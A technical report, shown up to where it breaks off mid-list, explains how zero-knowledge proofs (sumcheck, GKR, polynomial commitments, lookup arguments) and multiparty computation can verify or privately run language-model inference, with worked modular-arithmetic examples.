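# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation for verifying and sharing AI computations

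## What the two methods promise and the terms they use

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation are two branches of cryptography that let people rely on a computation without seeing everything that went into it. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs so that each learns only the agreed output. Cryptographers invented both in the 1980s, and over the past decade researchers have adapted them to neural networks. A prover can now show that a particular language model produced a particular reply, and several parties can jointly run a model on their private inputs.

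A customer who pays to use a named language model over the internet receives text that doesn't identify the model that produced it. The seller has a motive to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could cut its costs by quietly replacing a model of 405 billion parameters with one of 70 billion, or with a copy stored at lower numerical precision. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers, and 45.83% failed a check that tries to recognize a model from its answers to chosen questions. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These figures concern a grey market, not the official services. Recognizing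 a model by its answers is also a matter of probability, though repeated questioning can make it more reliable. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a statistical measure of substitution was 0.53 for a different base model and 0.04 for the same model with slightly altered sampling settings. Such tests can give a customer reason to suspect the service in general, but they provide no evidence about any single reply.

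Suppose a hospital wants a prediction about a patient from a model that a company owns. The hospital may not send the record out, and the company will not hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model worth paying for. *EncFormer* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, lists clinical text among the fields in which both inputs and predictions may be confidential. Under ordinary hosting, the hospital would have to trust the company's privacy policy and security, and such trust is sometimes misplaced. In November 2026, the security firm Dragos reported on an experiment in which it had planted decoy secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would steal them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many model providers, then dropped three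 of them. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution, as it explained in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

### Three goals

The customer in the first case needs assurance of correct execution, meaning that the stated model produced the stated output from the stated input. The hospital needs the inputs to stay hidden, and the company needs the weights to stay hidden. A method can achieve one of these goals without helping with the others.

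A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was run correctly and can hide the model's weights from the client. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The client sends an input x. The provider holds a model f with weights θ, computes the output y = f(x, θ), and builds a proof that f(x, θ) − y = 0. Both sides know x and y, while θ belongs to the witness, the secret and intermediate values that the prover needs to build the proof. The client checks the proof without receiving θ. The equation alone shows only that some set of weights produces y from x, so a cheating provider could use any weights it liked. To prevent this, the provider publishes a commitment beforehand, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and every later proof refers to that string.

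The arrangement does not help the hospital hide the patient's record from the provider, because the provider must run the model to build the proof and must see the record to run the model. "Hidden" in a proof always means hidden from the verifier. If the hospital ran the model on its own machines, it could prove to an insurer that an approved model had produced the prediction without showing the insurer the record, but it would need a copy of the weights.

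MPC solves the hospital's problem. The hospital contributes the record, the company contributes the weights, and they run a protocol that gives the hospital a prediction without showing either party the other's input. A basic protocol gives no evidence that the result is correct. The company could deviate from the protocol and corrupt the result. It could also follow the protocol but supply the weights of a cheaper model, and the protocol would compute that model's prediction, because each party chooses its own input. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing the literature on private inference as concerned with confidentiality, not verifiability.

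Neither method hides what can be inferred from the output. Someone who collects enough predictions can sometimes work out whether a given person's record was in the training data, even if the protocol keeps the weights secret.

Two related techniques, homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware, also appear in this report. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a server can run a model on an input it cannot read. Many systems combine it with MPC. Trusted hardware is a processor that isolates a program and signs a statement of what it ran. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) identifies trusted hardware as the approach that supports confidential inference at large scale today, though it requires trusting the hardware.

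### What a proof guarantees

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. They treated a proof as a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions, and showed that such a conversation can convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A prover wants to show that it knows a square root of 23 modulo 77, that is, a number whose square leaves the remainder 23 on division by 77. It knows such a number, 10, and wants to keep it secret. It picks a random number, say 6, and sends the square, 36. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the prover must reveal the 6, and the verifier checks that its square is 36. On tails, the prover must reveal the product of the random number and the secret, 60, and the verifier checks that 60 × 60 and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder. They do; it is 58. The two then repeat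 the exchange with a fresh random number. (A real protocol uses a modulus hundreds of digits long, since anyone can find a square root modulo 77 by trying.)

This little protocol has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. Whoever knows the root can answer both heads and tails.
- Soundness: a cheating prover gets a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. A prover able to give both answers for the same first message could divide one by the other (60 by 6) and obtain the root. A prover without the root can therefore prepare for one side of the coin at most, and fails at least half the time. After 100 rounds its chance of success is at most 1 in 2^100.
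- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The formal test is whether someone without the secret could produce records of the conversation that look just like real ones. Here it is easy. Decide on tails in advance, pick 60 at random, and work backwards to the first message, 36. If anyone can fabricate the record without the root, the record cannot contain information about the root.

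A proof system can have one of these properties without the others. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models that has a soundness error of 2^−103, or about one chance in 10^31, but is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few values from inside the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and so recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

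Most systems for neural networks produce a SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". A SNARK is a short proof, sent in one message, that takes much less work to check than the computation it covers takes to run. Proofs in general can require many messages between prover and verifier, and checking them can take as much work as the computation itself. A SNARK needs only one message because the prover can replace the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, which it applies to its own earlier messages and whose output it cannot control. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means that a successful prover must possess the witness, as with the square root above. A SNARK that is also zero-knowledge is called a zk-SNARK.

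### What multiparty computation guarantees

In 1982, Andrew Yao posed the founding problem of MPC, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. Later work in the 1980s extended this to any number of parties and any computable function. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which parties with private inputs x1 to xn compute y = f(x1, …, xn) and no party learns anything about another's input beyond what y reveals. Many protocols use secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when combined. For example, 20 can be split into 57 and 40, which add up to 20 modulo 77.

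The guarantees of such a protocol depend on how badly the parties may behave. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, while a malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. With the shares above, a malicious party could change its 57 to 58, and the number would become 21 without the other parties noticing. Protocols with malicious security add checks that expose such tampering, so that the honest parties can stop, but they take more resources to run. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, a survey (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reports that work on transformers commonly assumes semi-honest parties. Protocols often also assume that collusion is limited. In one popular three-party design, any two parties can read everything if they pool what they hold.

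The semi-honest assumption may be reasonable for the hospital and the company, because both have reputations and contracts to protect. It is a poor assumption for the customer of an anonymous reseller.

### The computation inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few features of their arithmetic explain why proving or sharing their computations takes so many resources. The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers then pass through a stack of similar layers. For each prompt, the layers use the same weights to compute new activations, which are the intermediate numbers passed from one layer to the next.

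Each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which lets the model combine information from different tokens. It multiplies the matrix of activations X by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output for a token is thus an average of the values, with the fractions deciding how much each token counts. The second part, the feed-forward network, treats each token separately: it multiplies by a weight matrix, applies a smooth curve such as GELU, which is close to zero for very negative numbers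 and close to the number itself for large positive ones, and multiplies by another weight matrix. Between these parts the model normalizes the activations. In the common version, called LayerNorm, it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.

Li and colleagues sort these operations into linear and non-linear ones. The matrix products are linear layers that use only additions and multiplications, which both cryptographic methods handle directly. Softmax, GELU and normalization are non-linear and need exponentials, divisions and square roots, which require special treatment in both methods.

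A language model works in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which involves large matrix products. In decoding it produces the reply one token at a time. The last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the serving program picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The model then runs again with that token appended, so a single different choice early on can change everything after it.

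### Why floating-point numbers fit badly

AI chips compute in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of leading digits and rounds off the rest. The rounding makes results depend on the order of operations. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial language models return varying answers to the same prompt even when set to pick the highest-scoring token every time. Solberg notes that floating-point results change with the program that performs a step, the other requests in the same batch, and the order of summation. This is a basic difficulty for proofs, because the statement "this model gives this output" has no exact meaning if the same model can give two different outputs for the same input.

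Proofs and secret shares use arithmetic in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p. Field arithmetic is exact, and the order in which numbers are added or multiplied doesn't change the result. But a field has no measure of how close two numbers are, and no built-in way to round a number or tell which of two is larger. Modulo 7, for example, one half is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves the remainder 1. Many MPC protocols instead use the integers modulo a power of two, which present much the same difficulties.

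The usual remedy is to rewrite the network as an integer model, which uses whole-number arithmetic. For example, the model might multiply each value by 256, storing 0.75 as 192 and 1.5 as 384. The product of these two integers, 73,728, has been scaled by 256 twice, so the program has to divide by 256 to get 288, which stands for 1.125. Usually the division leaves a remainder to round off, but a field has no rounding operation. The model needs this rounding after matrix products throughout the network.

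The size of the numbers is also a problem, because in a field, a number that passes p wraps around to a small one. Sable works with a prime near 2^31, and Solberg calculates that adding up 2^15 products of 8-bit integers, an ordinary step in a large model, can reach 2^29. If a value did wrap, an equation could hold in the field but be false for the integers, and a dishonest prover could exploit this. Larger primes allow larger values before wrapping but slow the computation. Xia and colleagues point out that AI hardware is built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas the field elements in proofs take between 31 and about 256 bits. Until very recently, provers on graphics chips did not use the circuits that make those chips fast at matrix multiplication.

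The table sets the two methods beside an ordinary hosted model, for the simplest case of one client and one model owner.

| | Ordinary hosted model | Zero-knowledge proof | MPC, basic protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The prover; the verifier sees only a commitment | The model owner; no other party can read them |
| Who holds the input | The client and the provider | The client and the prover | The client; no other party can read it |
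| Who computes | The provider | The prover, which runs the model and builds the proof | All parties together, sometimes with helper servers |
| Who is convinced that the output is correct | Only those who trust the provider | Anyone who checks the proof against the commitment | Only those who trust the parties to follow the protocol and use the right inputs |

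## Proving a matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products, and a verifier can check such a product with much less work than computing it. Rusins Freivalds found the simplest method in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Computing AB in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column of n numbers, x, and compares Cx with A(Bx). This takes three products of a matrix and a column, or 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times less work than computing AB.

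A correct C passes the test for every x. Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* why a wrong C almost always fails, using the column x = (1, t, t², …, tⁿ⁻¹) for a random t in a field of p elements. Each entry of Cx is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients form one row of C, and the matching entry of A(Bx) is the polynomial for the same row of the true product. Two different polynomials of degree at most n − 1 agree at no more than n − 1 points. So even if only one entry of C is wrong, the test misses it with probability at most (n − 1)/p.

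Take these matrices, with all arithmetic modulo 97:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

For t = 10, the column is x = (1, 10). Then Bx = (65, 87), and both A(Bx) and Cx equal (45, 58). If the prover changes the 50 in C to 51, Cx becomes (45, 68) and the check fails.

In Freivalds' test, the verifier must hold all three matrices. In a language model, A typically contains activations and B contains weights, and the provider may want to keep both secret. C is an intermediate result the client doesn't need, and sending it would take n² numbers. The sumcheck protocol checks the same product without sending any of the matrices. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* notes that the length of the sumcheck protocol's messages grows only with the logarithm of n.

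### Extending a matrix to a polynomial

Sumcheck works on polynomials, so the parties first turn each matrix into one. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the polynomial for A is

A(r, k) = 1·(1 − r)(1 − k) + 2·(1 − r)k + 3·r(1 − k) + 4·rk = 1 + 2r + k.

When r and k are each 0 or 1, three of the four terms are zero and the fourth gives the entry in row r and column k. But r and k can be any elements of the field. For example, A(3, 4) = 11, although the matrix has no row 3 or column 4. This polynomial is the multilinear extension of the matrix. "Multilinear" means no variable has an exponent above one. Only one multilinear polynomial matches all the entries of a given matrix.

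A larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of the row number and of the column number, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 12 + 12. The general formula is

A(r, k) = Σ Aᵢⱼ χᵢ(r) χⱼ(k), summed over all rows i and columns j,

where r and k are now lists of field elements. The factor χᵢ(r) is a product with one term per digit of i: the matching element of r where the digit is 1, and one minus that element where the digit is 0. If a dimension is not a power of two, the prover pads the matrix with zeros.

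*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the value of this polynomial at a random point as a fingerprint of the whole matrix. Changing one entry changes the polynomial, and by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different multilinear polynomials in v variables over a field of |F| elements agree on at most a fraction v/|F| of all points. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this bound is 24/|F|.

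### The sumcheck protocol

The definition of matrix multiplication carries over to the extensions:

C(r, s) = Σ A(r, k) B(k, s), summed over all k whose digits are 0 or 1.

Both sides are multilinear in r and s and agree on every entry of C, so they agree for all r and s in the field. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised sumcheck for sums of this kind around 1990, and Thaler adapted it to matrix products in 2013. If the shared dimension of A and B is m, the index k has ℓ = log₂ m bits, so the protocol takes ℓ rounds.

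1. The verifier picks random r and s. The prover's claim is that C(r, s) equals some value v.
2. The prover replaces the first digit of k by a variable X, adds up the products over all values of the other digits, and sends the resulting polynomial g₁(X). A and B each contribute one factor of X at most, so g₁ is quadratic and three numbers describe it.
3. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v. It then sends a random field element t₁, and the new claim is that the sum with the first digit fixed at t₁ equals g₁(t₁).
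4. They repeat this for each remaining digit. In the end the claim concerns one value of each matrix: A(r, t) · B(t, s) should equal the last polynomial's value at the last challenge, where t is the list of challenges.

Suppose that v is false. The values of the true polynomial g₁ at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, not to v, so a prover who sends g₁ fails immediately. The prover must send a different quadratic polynomial, which can agree with g₁ at no more than two points. Unless t₁ is one of those points, the new claim is also false, and the prover faces the same problem in the next round. If no later random point rescues the prover, it ends the last round with a false claim about A(r, t) · B(t, s).

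A cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/|F| in each round. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this adds up to at most 24/|F| over twelve rounds. The chance that r and s miss the error in C adds at most another 24/|F|, for a total of 48/|F|. With the 31-bit prime that Solberg uses for Sable, that would be about one in 44 million, which is too high if the prover can try repeatedly. Sable therefore draws these challenges from a larger field built on the same prime, with about 2^124 elements, which lowers the bound to about 2^−118.

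In the small example, k has one digit, so there is one round. Let the verifier pick r = 3 and s = 5. The extensions of B and C are

B(k, s) = 5 + 2k + s and C(r, s) = 19 + 24r + 3s + 4rs,

so the claim is C(3, 5) = 166, which is 69 modulo 97. The prover sends

g(X) = A(3, X) · B(X, 5) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X².

The verifier finds g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166 = 69, as required. It then picks the challenge X = 4, which leaves the claim g(4) = 198 = 4 to check. Here the verifier has the matrices and can do this itself: A(3, 4) = 11, B(4, 5) = 18, and 11 × 18 = 198 = 4.

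If the prover changes the 50 in C to 51, the extension of C becomes 19 + 24r + 3s + 5rs, and the claimed value at (3, 5) becomes 181 = 84 modulo 97. The true polynomial's values at 0 and 1 still add up to 69, so the check fails. The prover could instead send a false polynomial, such as 70 + 39X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 84. At X = 4 this polynomial gives 64, but A(3, 4) · B(4, 5) is 4. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at X = 0, so it passes for one challenge out of 97.

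The prover can compute C by any method, such as ordinary software on a graphics chip. For the proof, it first combines the rows of A into one list, A(r, k) for every k, and the columns of B into another, B(k, s). In the example these are (7, 8) and (10, 12). This step takes time proportional to the size of the two matrices. Each round then halves the length of both lists. After a challenge t, the prover replaces each pair of entries a₀ and a₁ with (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁. With t = 4, the pair (7, 8) becomes 11.

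In measurements from Georgetown University's slides, a naive program took 2.17 seconds to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The proof took the prover another 0.03 seconds and the verifier 0.09 seconds, and required 264 bytes of messages. For matrices twice as wide, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the prover's extra work took 0.13 seconds. The proof would add proportionally more time in a working AI system, because AI chips multiply low-precision numbers far faster than a naive program does.

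Combining the rows and columns is the slowest part of the protocol, and *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, speeds it up. Its example is a 3,072 × 768 weight matrix from GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Padding turns it into a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, for which the usual method takes about 8.4 million field multiplications and 4.2 million additions. But the prover can skip the padding, which is all zeros. The remaining entries are small integers, so the prover can compute every multiple it might need in advance by repeated addition. This leaves about 4.5 million additions. If one multiplication takes as long as five additions, the new method is about ten times faster.

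### Chaining claims backward through the layers

In a real model the verifier has neither the activations nor the weights, so it cannot compute the last two values itself. The prover states them, 11 and 18 in the example, and the verifier checks that their product is 4. This leaves two claims to check, A(3, 4) = 11 about the activations and B(4, 5) = 18 about the weights.

The activations in A are the output of the preceding layer, so the claim about them has the same form as the original claim about C. The parties run sumcheck again on that layer, then on each earlier layer, until they reach a claim about the model's input, which the client knows and can evaluate itself. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced this method, known as the GKR protocol, in 2008.

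The original protocol covers any computation made of addition and multiplication gates arranged in layers. Write Wᵢ(z) for the output of gate z in layer i, with layers numbered back from the output. Then

Wᵢ(z) = Σ [add(z, b, c)(Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + mult(z, b, c) Wᵢ₊₁(b) Wᵢ₊₁(c)],

summed over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer before. The function add is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of b and c and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Each layer is again a large sum, and sumcheck reduces a claim about it to claims about the layer before. Thaler shows that if the wiring follows a regular pattern, the verifier's work grows with the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of gates, plus the time to read the input. For matrix products, the special protocol takes the prover less work than a circuit of separate gates, so Qu and colleagues use it for the products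 and GKR circuits for the other additions and multiplications.

In a transformer's attention scores QKᵀ, both factors are activations, so both final claims pass to earlier steps. The queries, keys and values all come from the same activations, which leaves three claims about one matrix at three points. Thaler merges two such claims by drawing the line through their points. The prover sends the matrix's extension restricted to this line, which is a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial gives the two claimed values, then picks a random point on the line, leaving only the claim at that point. Liang and colleagues instead multiply one claim by a random number, add the other, and run sumcheck on the total.

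They proved layers of a modified transformer that uses polynomials in place of softmax and the activation function, and takes the normalization factors as inputs. One layer with eight attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel, needs 22 sumchecks for its matrix products. An ordinary transformer also needs lookup arguments for softmax, normalization and rounding. These arguments show that every input-output pair in such a step appears in a fixed table.

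### Committing to the weights

Claims about weights, such as B(4, 5) = 18, can't be reduced to claims about an earlier layer. If the prover could choose B at this stage, it could choose a matrix with 18 in every entry, whose extension is 18 everywhere. The prover must therefore publish a commitment to the weights before the verifier picks any random point. When the chain of sumchecks reaches the claim about B, the prover opens the commitment at the point in the claim by sending the value and a short proof that the committed matrix's extension has that value there.

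The prover commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment for every client and request. In Qu and colleagues' system, the prover makes new commitments only to values that depend on the input, such as rounded intermediate results. The openings differ for each proof because nobody knows the random points in advance.

One family of commitments uses elliptic curves. Anyone can compute the curve point zG from a number z and a fixed point G, but no one knows a practical way to recover z from zG on an ordinary computer. Adding two such points gives the point that hides the sum of their numbers. In the KZG scheme, someone first picks a secret random number for each variable, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, publishes the point χᵢ(τ)G for every matrix entry, and then erases the secrets. The prover multiplies each published point by the matching weight and adds the results to get a single point, B(τ)G, which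 hides the value of the weight polynomial B at the secret location τ.

To open the commitment at (4, 5), the prover uses the identity

B(τ₁, τ₂) − 18 = 2(τ₁ − 4) + 1(τ₂ − 5).

The prover sends points that hide the multipliers 2 and 1. The verifier checks the equation with a pairing, an operation on curve points that can multiply two hidden numbers once. If the prover claimed 19 instead of 18, no such multipliers would exist, because at (4, 5) the right side is zero and the left side would not be. But someone who had kept τ could solve the equation for any value and forge an opening. Having many people contribute to the secrets in turn reduces this risk, because only one of them needs to erase their part.

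Liang and colleagues put a KZG opening at 32 bytes plus 48 for each variable, or 1,184 bytes for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The public parameters for a matrix of that size take about 1.6 gigabytes. Hyrax, another elliptic-curve scheme, needs no secret setup. Its prover commits to each column of the matrix separately, so the commitment is a list of 4,096 points.

The second family uses hash functions and error-correcting codes. Solberg's prover treats a list of N weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at 2N points. Two different lists agree on fewer than N of these values, so a change to one weight changes more than half of them. The prover then builds a Merkle tree: it hashes the values in small groups, hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which can serve as the commitment. (Sable publishes the 128 hashes at depth seven of the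 tree.)

To open the commitment, the prover uses random challenges to halve the encoded list repeatedly until one number remains, which is the value of the extension at the chosen point. It commits to the shorter lists as it goes. The verifier checks the hashes and the halving steps at a random sample of positions. Any dishonest list must differ from every valid encoding in many places, so a modest sample is enough, and Sable uses 153 positions.

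The following table compares the schemes for a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. It draws mainly on Thaler's comparison.

| | KZG | Hyrax | Hash-based schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 48 bytes | 4,096 curve points | One hash, or a short list of hashes |
| Opening | About 1.2 kB | About 4,096 numbers, or a few dozen with an added protocol | Usually 100 kB or more |
| Prover's main work | Multiplying a curve point by every weight | The same, on curves that need not support pairings | Encoding and hashing |
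| Setup | Secret numbers that someone must erase | Random public points | Choice of a hash function |
| Against a quantum computer | Forgeable | Forgeable | Plausibly secure |

The difference in size carries over to complete proofs. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system that uses elliptic curves, has proofs of less than 200 kB for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg's hash-based proofs take 106 to 477 MiB for models of about 30 billion parameters. Part of the difference comes from design choices, since Solberg puts the proofs of FlashProve, another hash-based system from Anthropic, at about 18.8 MB.

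Prover speed is harder to compare. In 2023 Thaler judged the prover of FRI, a widely used hash-based scheme, to be fairly slow, and rated discrete-logarithm schemes such as Hyrax about as fast as the fastest hash-based ones. Designers can also speed up the prover by accepting larger proofs. With a code that doubles the length of the list instead of multiplying it by 16, FRI's prover is about eight times faster and its proofs are about four times larger. Since 2023, hash-based provers have moved to 31-bit fields, while elliptic-curve systems still need numbers of about 256 bits, so hash-based schemes are probably now faster for large models.

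A large quantum computer could recover z from zG, and its owner could then open a KZG or Hyrax commitment to false values. A proof that someone checked before such a machine existed would remain convincing. Hash-based commitments are safer for proofs that people may first check decades from now.

### Adding zero knowledge

The messages described so far leak information about the weights. In the example, the claim B(4, 5) = 18 gives the verifier one linear equation in the four weights of B, and four such equations at different points would usually reveal all four weights. The polynomial g(X) also depends on the weights, so provers use masks to hide both the polynomial and the claimed value of B.

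Before the sumcheck, the prover commits to a random polynomial, say p(X) = 31 + 5X + 60X², and announces p(0) + p(1) = 127 = 30 (mod 97). The verifier sends a random nonzero multiplier, say 2, and the parties run sumcheck on g + 2p. The claim is now 69 + 2 × 30 = 32. The prover sends 35 + 34X + 25X². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 32, but its coefficients look random to the verifier. At X = 4, this polynomial equals 86. The prover opens p(4) = 41, and the verifier subtracts 2 × 41 from 86 to recover the claim of 4.

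The final values 11 and 18 need masks too. The prover can add a random multiple of k(1 − k) to the polynomial for B. This term is zero at k = 0 and k = 1, so it changes the value at k = 4 but not the weights or the sum. The commitment must also hide its contents. Sable's does not, since each proof reveals encoded weights at the sampled positions. Qu and colleagues describe their protocol without masks and note that adding masking polynomials can make it zero-knowledge.

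### Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash

This protocol requires a verifier who is online to send challenges, and the prover must send each polynomial before learning the challenge for it. A prover who knew in advance that the challenge would be 4 could defend the altered matrix with the polynomial 37 + 8X + 2X². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 84, as the false claim requires, and at X = 4 it gives 4, the correct value.

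A SNARK takes its challenges from a hash function instead, a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. Liang and colleagues hash the statement, the weight commitments, and every message and challenge so far, including the polynomial that the new challenge will test. The prover cannot fit the polynomial to the challenge, because any change to the polynomial produces a new, unpredictable challenge. If a designer leaves something out of the hash, the prover may be able to choose it after learning the challenge. Anyone can check the finished proof by recomputing the hashes. A Sable proof involves about a million such challenges.

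Without a live verifier, a cheating prover can make unlimited attempts in private. In a field of 97 elements, it would succeed within a few dozen tries. The soundness error of each attempt must therefore be small enough that even an enormous number of attempts would almost certainly fail. Solberg's bound on the total error is the interactive protocol's error times the number of hashes the prover computes. With Sable's error of 2^−103, a prover who computed 2^60 hashes would have at most one chance in 2^43 of succeeding, or about one in nine trillion. This calculation treats the hash function as perfectly random, an assumption called the random-oracle model.

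## Proving softmax, normalization and rounding

Sumcheck can prove a model's matrix products, but softmax, normalization and rounding also need exponentials, square roots, rounded divisions and comparisons, which finite-field arithmetic does not provide in a usable form.

A prover can build the missing operations from additions and multiplications, but it needs many of them. To show that a number lies between 0 and 2^23 − 1, it can commit to 23 more numbers, show that each is 0 or 1 by showing that it satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, and show that they are the binary digits of the first number. It can then compare two small numbers by showing that their difference lies in such a range. An exponential takes even more work, because a polynomial that matches its values at 2^23 points generally has a degree close to 2^23, and a low-degree polynomial approximates it closely only over a short interval.

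### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument replaces these constructions with a table of inputs and outputs that both sides agree on beforehand. The prover computes each non-linear step with ordinary software, then proves that every input-output pair it used is a row of the table. Sable uses LogUp, a lookup argument that Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022.

A table for e^(−x) might have four entries, with outputs counted in eighths. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, 8e^(−x) rounds to 8, 3, 1 and 0, so the rows are (0, 8), (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10, and turns each row (x, y) into the number x + 10y. The table becomes 80, 31, 12 and 3. A false pair such as (12, 0) would also become 12, but the prover commits to its pairs before it learns the multiplier, so it can't choose a false pair to match a row's number.

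Suppose the computation needs e^(−x) for x = 0, 2, 1 and 2. The prover's four lookups are then 80, 12, 31 and 12. It also commits to the multiplicity of each table row, meaning how often it used that row: once for 80, once for 31, twice for 12 and never for 3. If a₁ to a_N are the lookups and m(v) is the multiplicity of row v, the LogUp identity is

Σ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(X − v),

with the left sum over all lookups and the right sum over all rows of the table. In the example,

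1/(X − 80) + 1/(X − 12) + 1/(X − 31) + 1/(X − 12) = 1/(X − 80) + 1/(X − 31) + 2/(X − 12) + 0/(X − 3).

The verifier tests the identity at a random X, say 85. The denominators on the left are 5, 73, 54 and 73, and modulo 97 their inverses are 39, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 56. The right side is 39 + 9 + 2 × 4 + 0, which is also 56.

If the prover replaces one (2, 1) with the false pair (2, 3), that lookup becomes 32. Its term at X = 85 is 1/53 = 11, and the left side rises to 63. The right side would also have to equal 63, but the prover committed to the multiplicities before it learned X. No term on the right can match 1/(X − 32) for every X, because 32 is not in the table. Whatever multiplicities the prover chose, the two sides agree for at most four of the 97 values of X. Sable draws X from a field of about 2^124 elements instead of 97.

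The verifier does not add up the fractions itself. The prover adds them in pairs, using

n₀/q₀ + n₁/q₁ = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀)/(q₀q₁),

and repeats this until one fraction is left. In the honest example, the first pair gives 78/74 modulo 97, the second gives 30/62, and their sum is 72/29, which is again 56. These steps use only additions and multiplications in regular layers, so the GKR protocol can prove them, and the prover commits to nothing that depends on X.

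LogUp is sound only if the number of lookups is smaller than the prime. A prover that used the false pair (2, 3) 97 times would add the term 97/(X − 32) to the left side, and that term is zero modulo 97. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Sable therefore divides them into chunks of at most 2^30 lookups, and the prover commits to separate multiplicities for each chunk.

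A lookup can also do the work of the 23 binary digits. If the table contains a row (k, v) for every v from 0 to 2^k − 1, a single lookup of (23, u) proves that u lies in the right range. Such a lookup is called a range check. Sable keeps all its fixed tables in one large table of 2^26 rows, whose first column identifies the operation. These are the main parts:

| Step | Rows | What one lookup proves |
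|---|---|---|
| Softmax, exponential | 8,388,608 | The output is e^(−x), on a scale from 0 to 1,024 |
| Softmax, division | 32,768 | The output is the reciprocal of a 16-bit number |
| Normalization | 49,152 | The output is one over the square root of a 16-bit number |
| Activation function (SiLU, a relative of GELU) | 32,769 | The output lies on the curve |
| Rounding and comparison | 33,554,431 | A number lies between 0 and 2^k − 1, for some k up to 24 |

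### Softmax as a series of lookups

To prove the softmax for one token, Sable's prover goes through these steps:

1. It finds the largest score, M, and proves that M is one of the token's scores.
2. For each score s, it looks up the exponential of −(M − s).
3. It adds up these exponentials to get the denominator D.
4. It multiplies the exponentials by the values V and adds the products. This is a matrix product, so sumcheck covers it.
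5. It writes D as a power of two times a 16-bit number, looks up the reciprocal of that number, multiplies the result of step 4 by it, and rounds.

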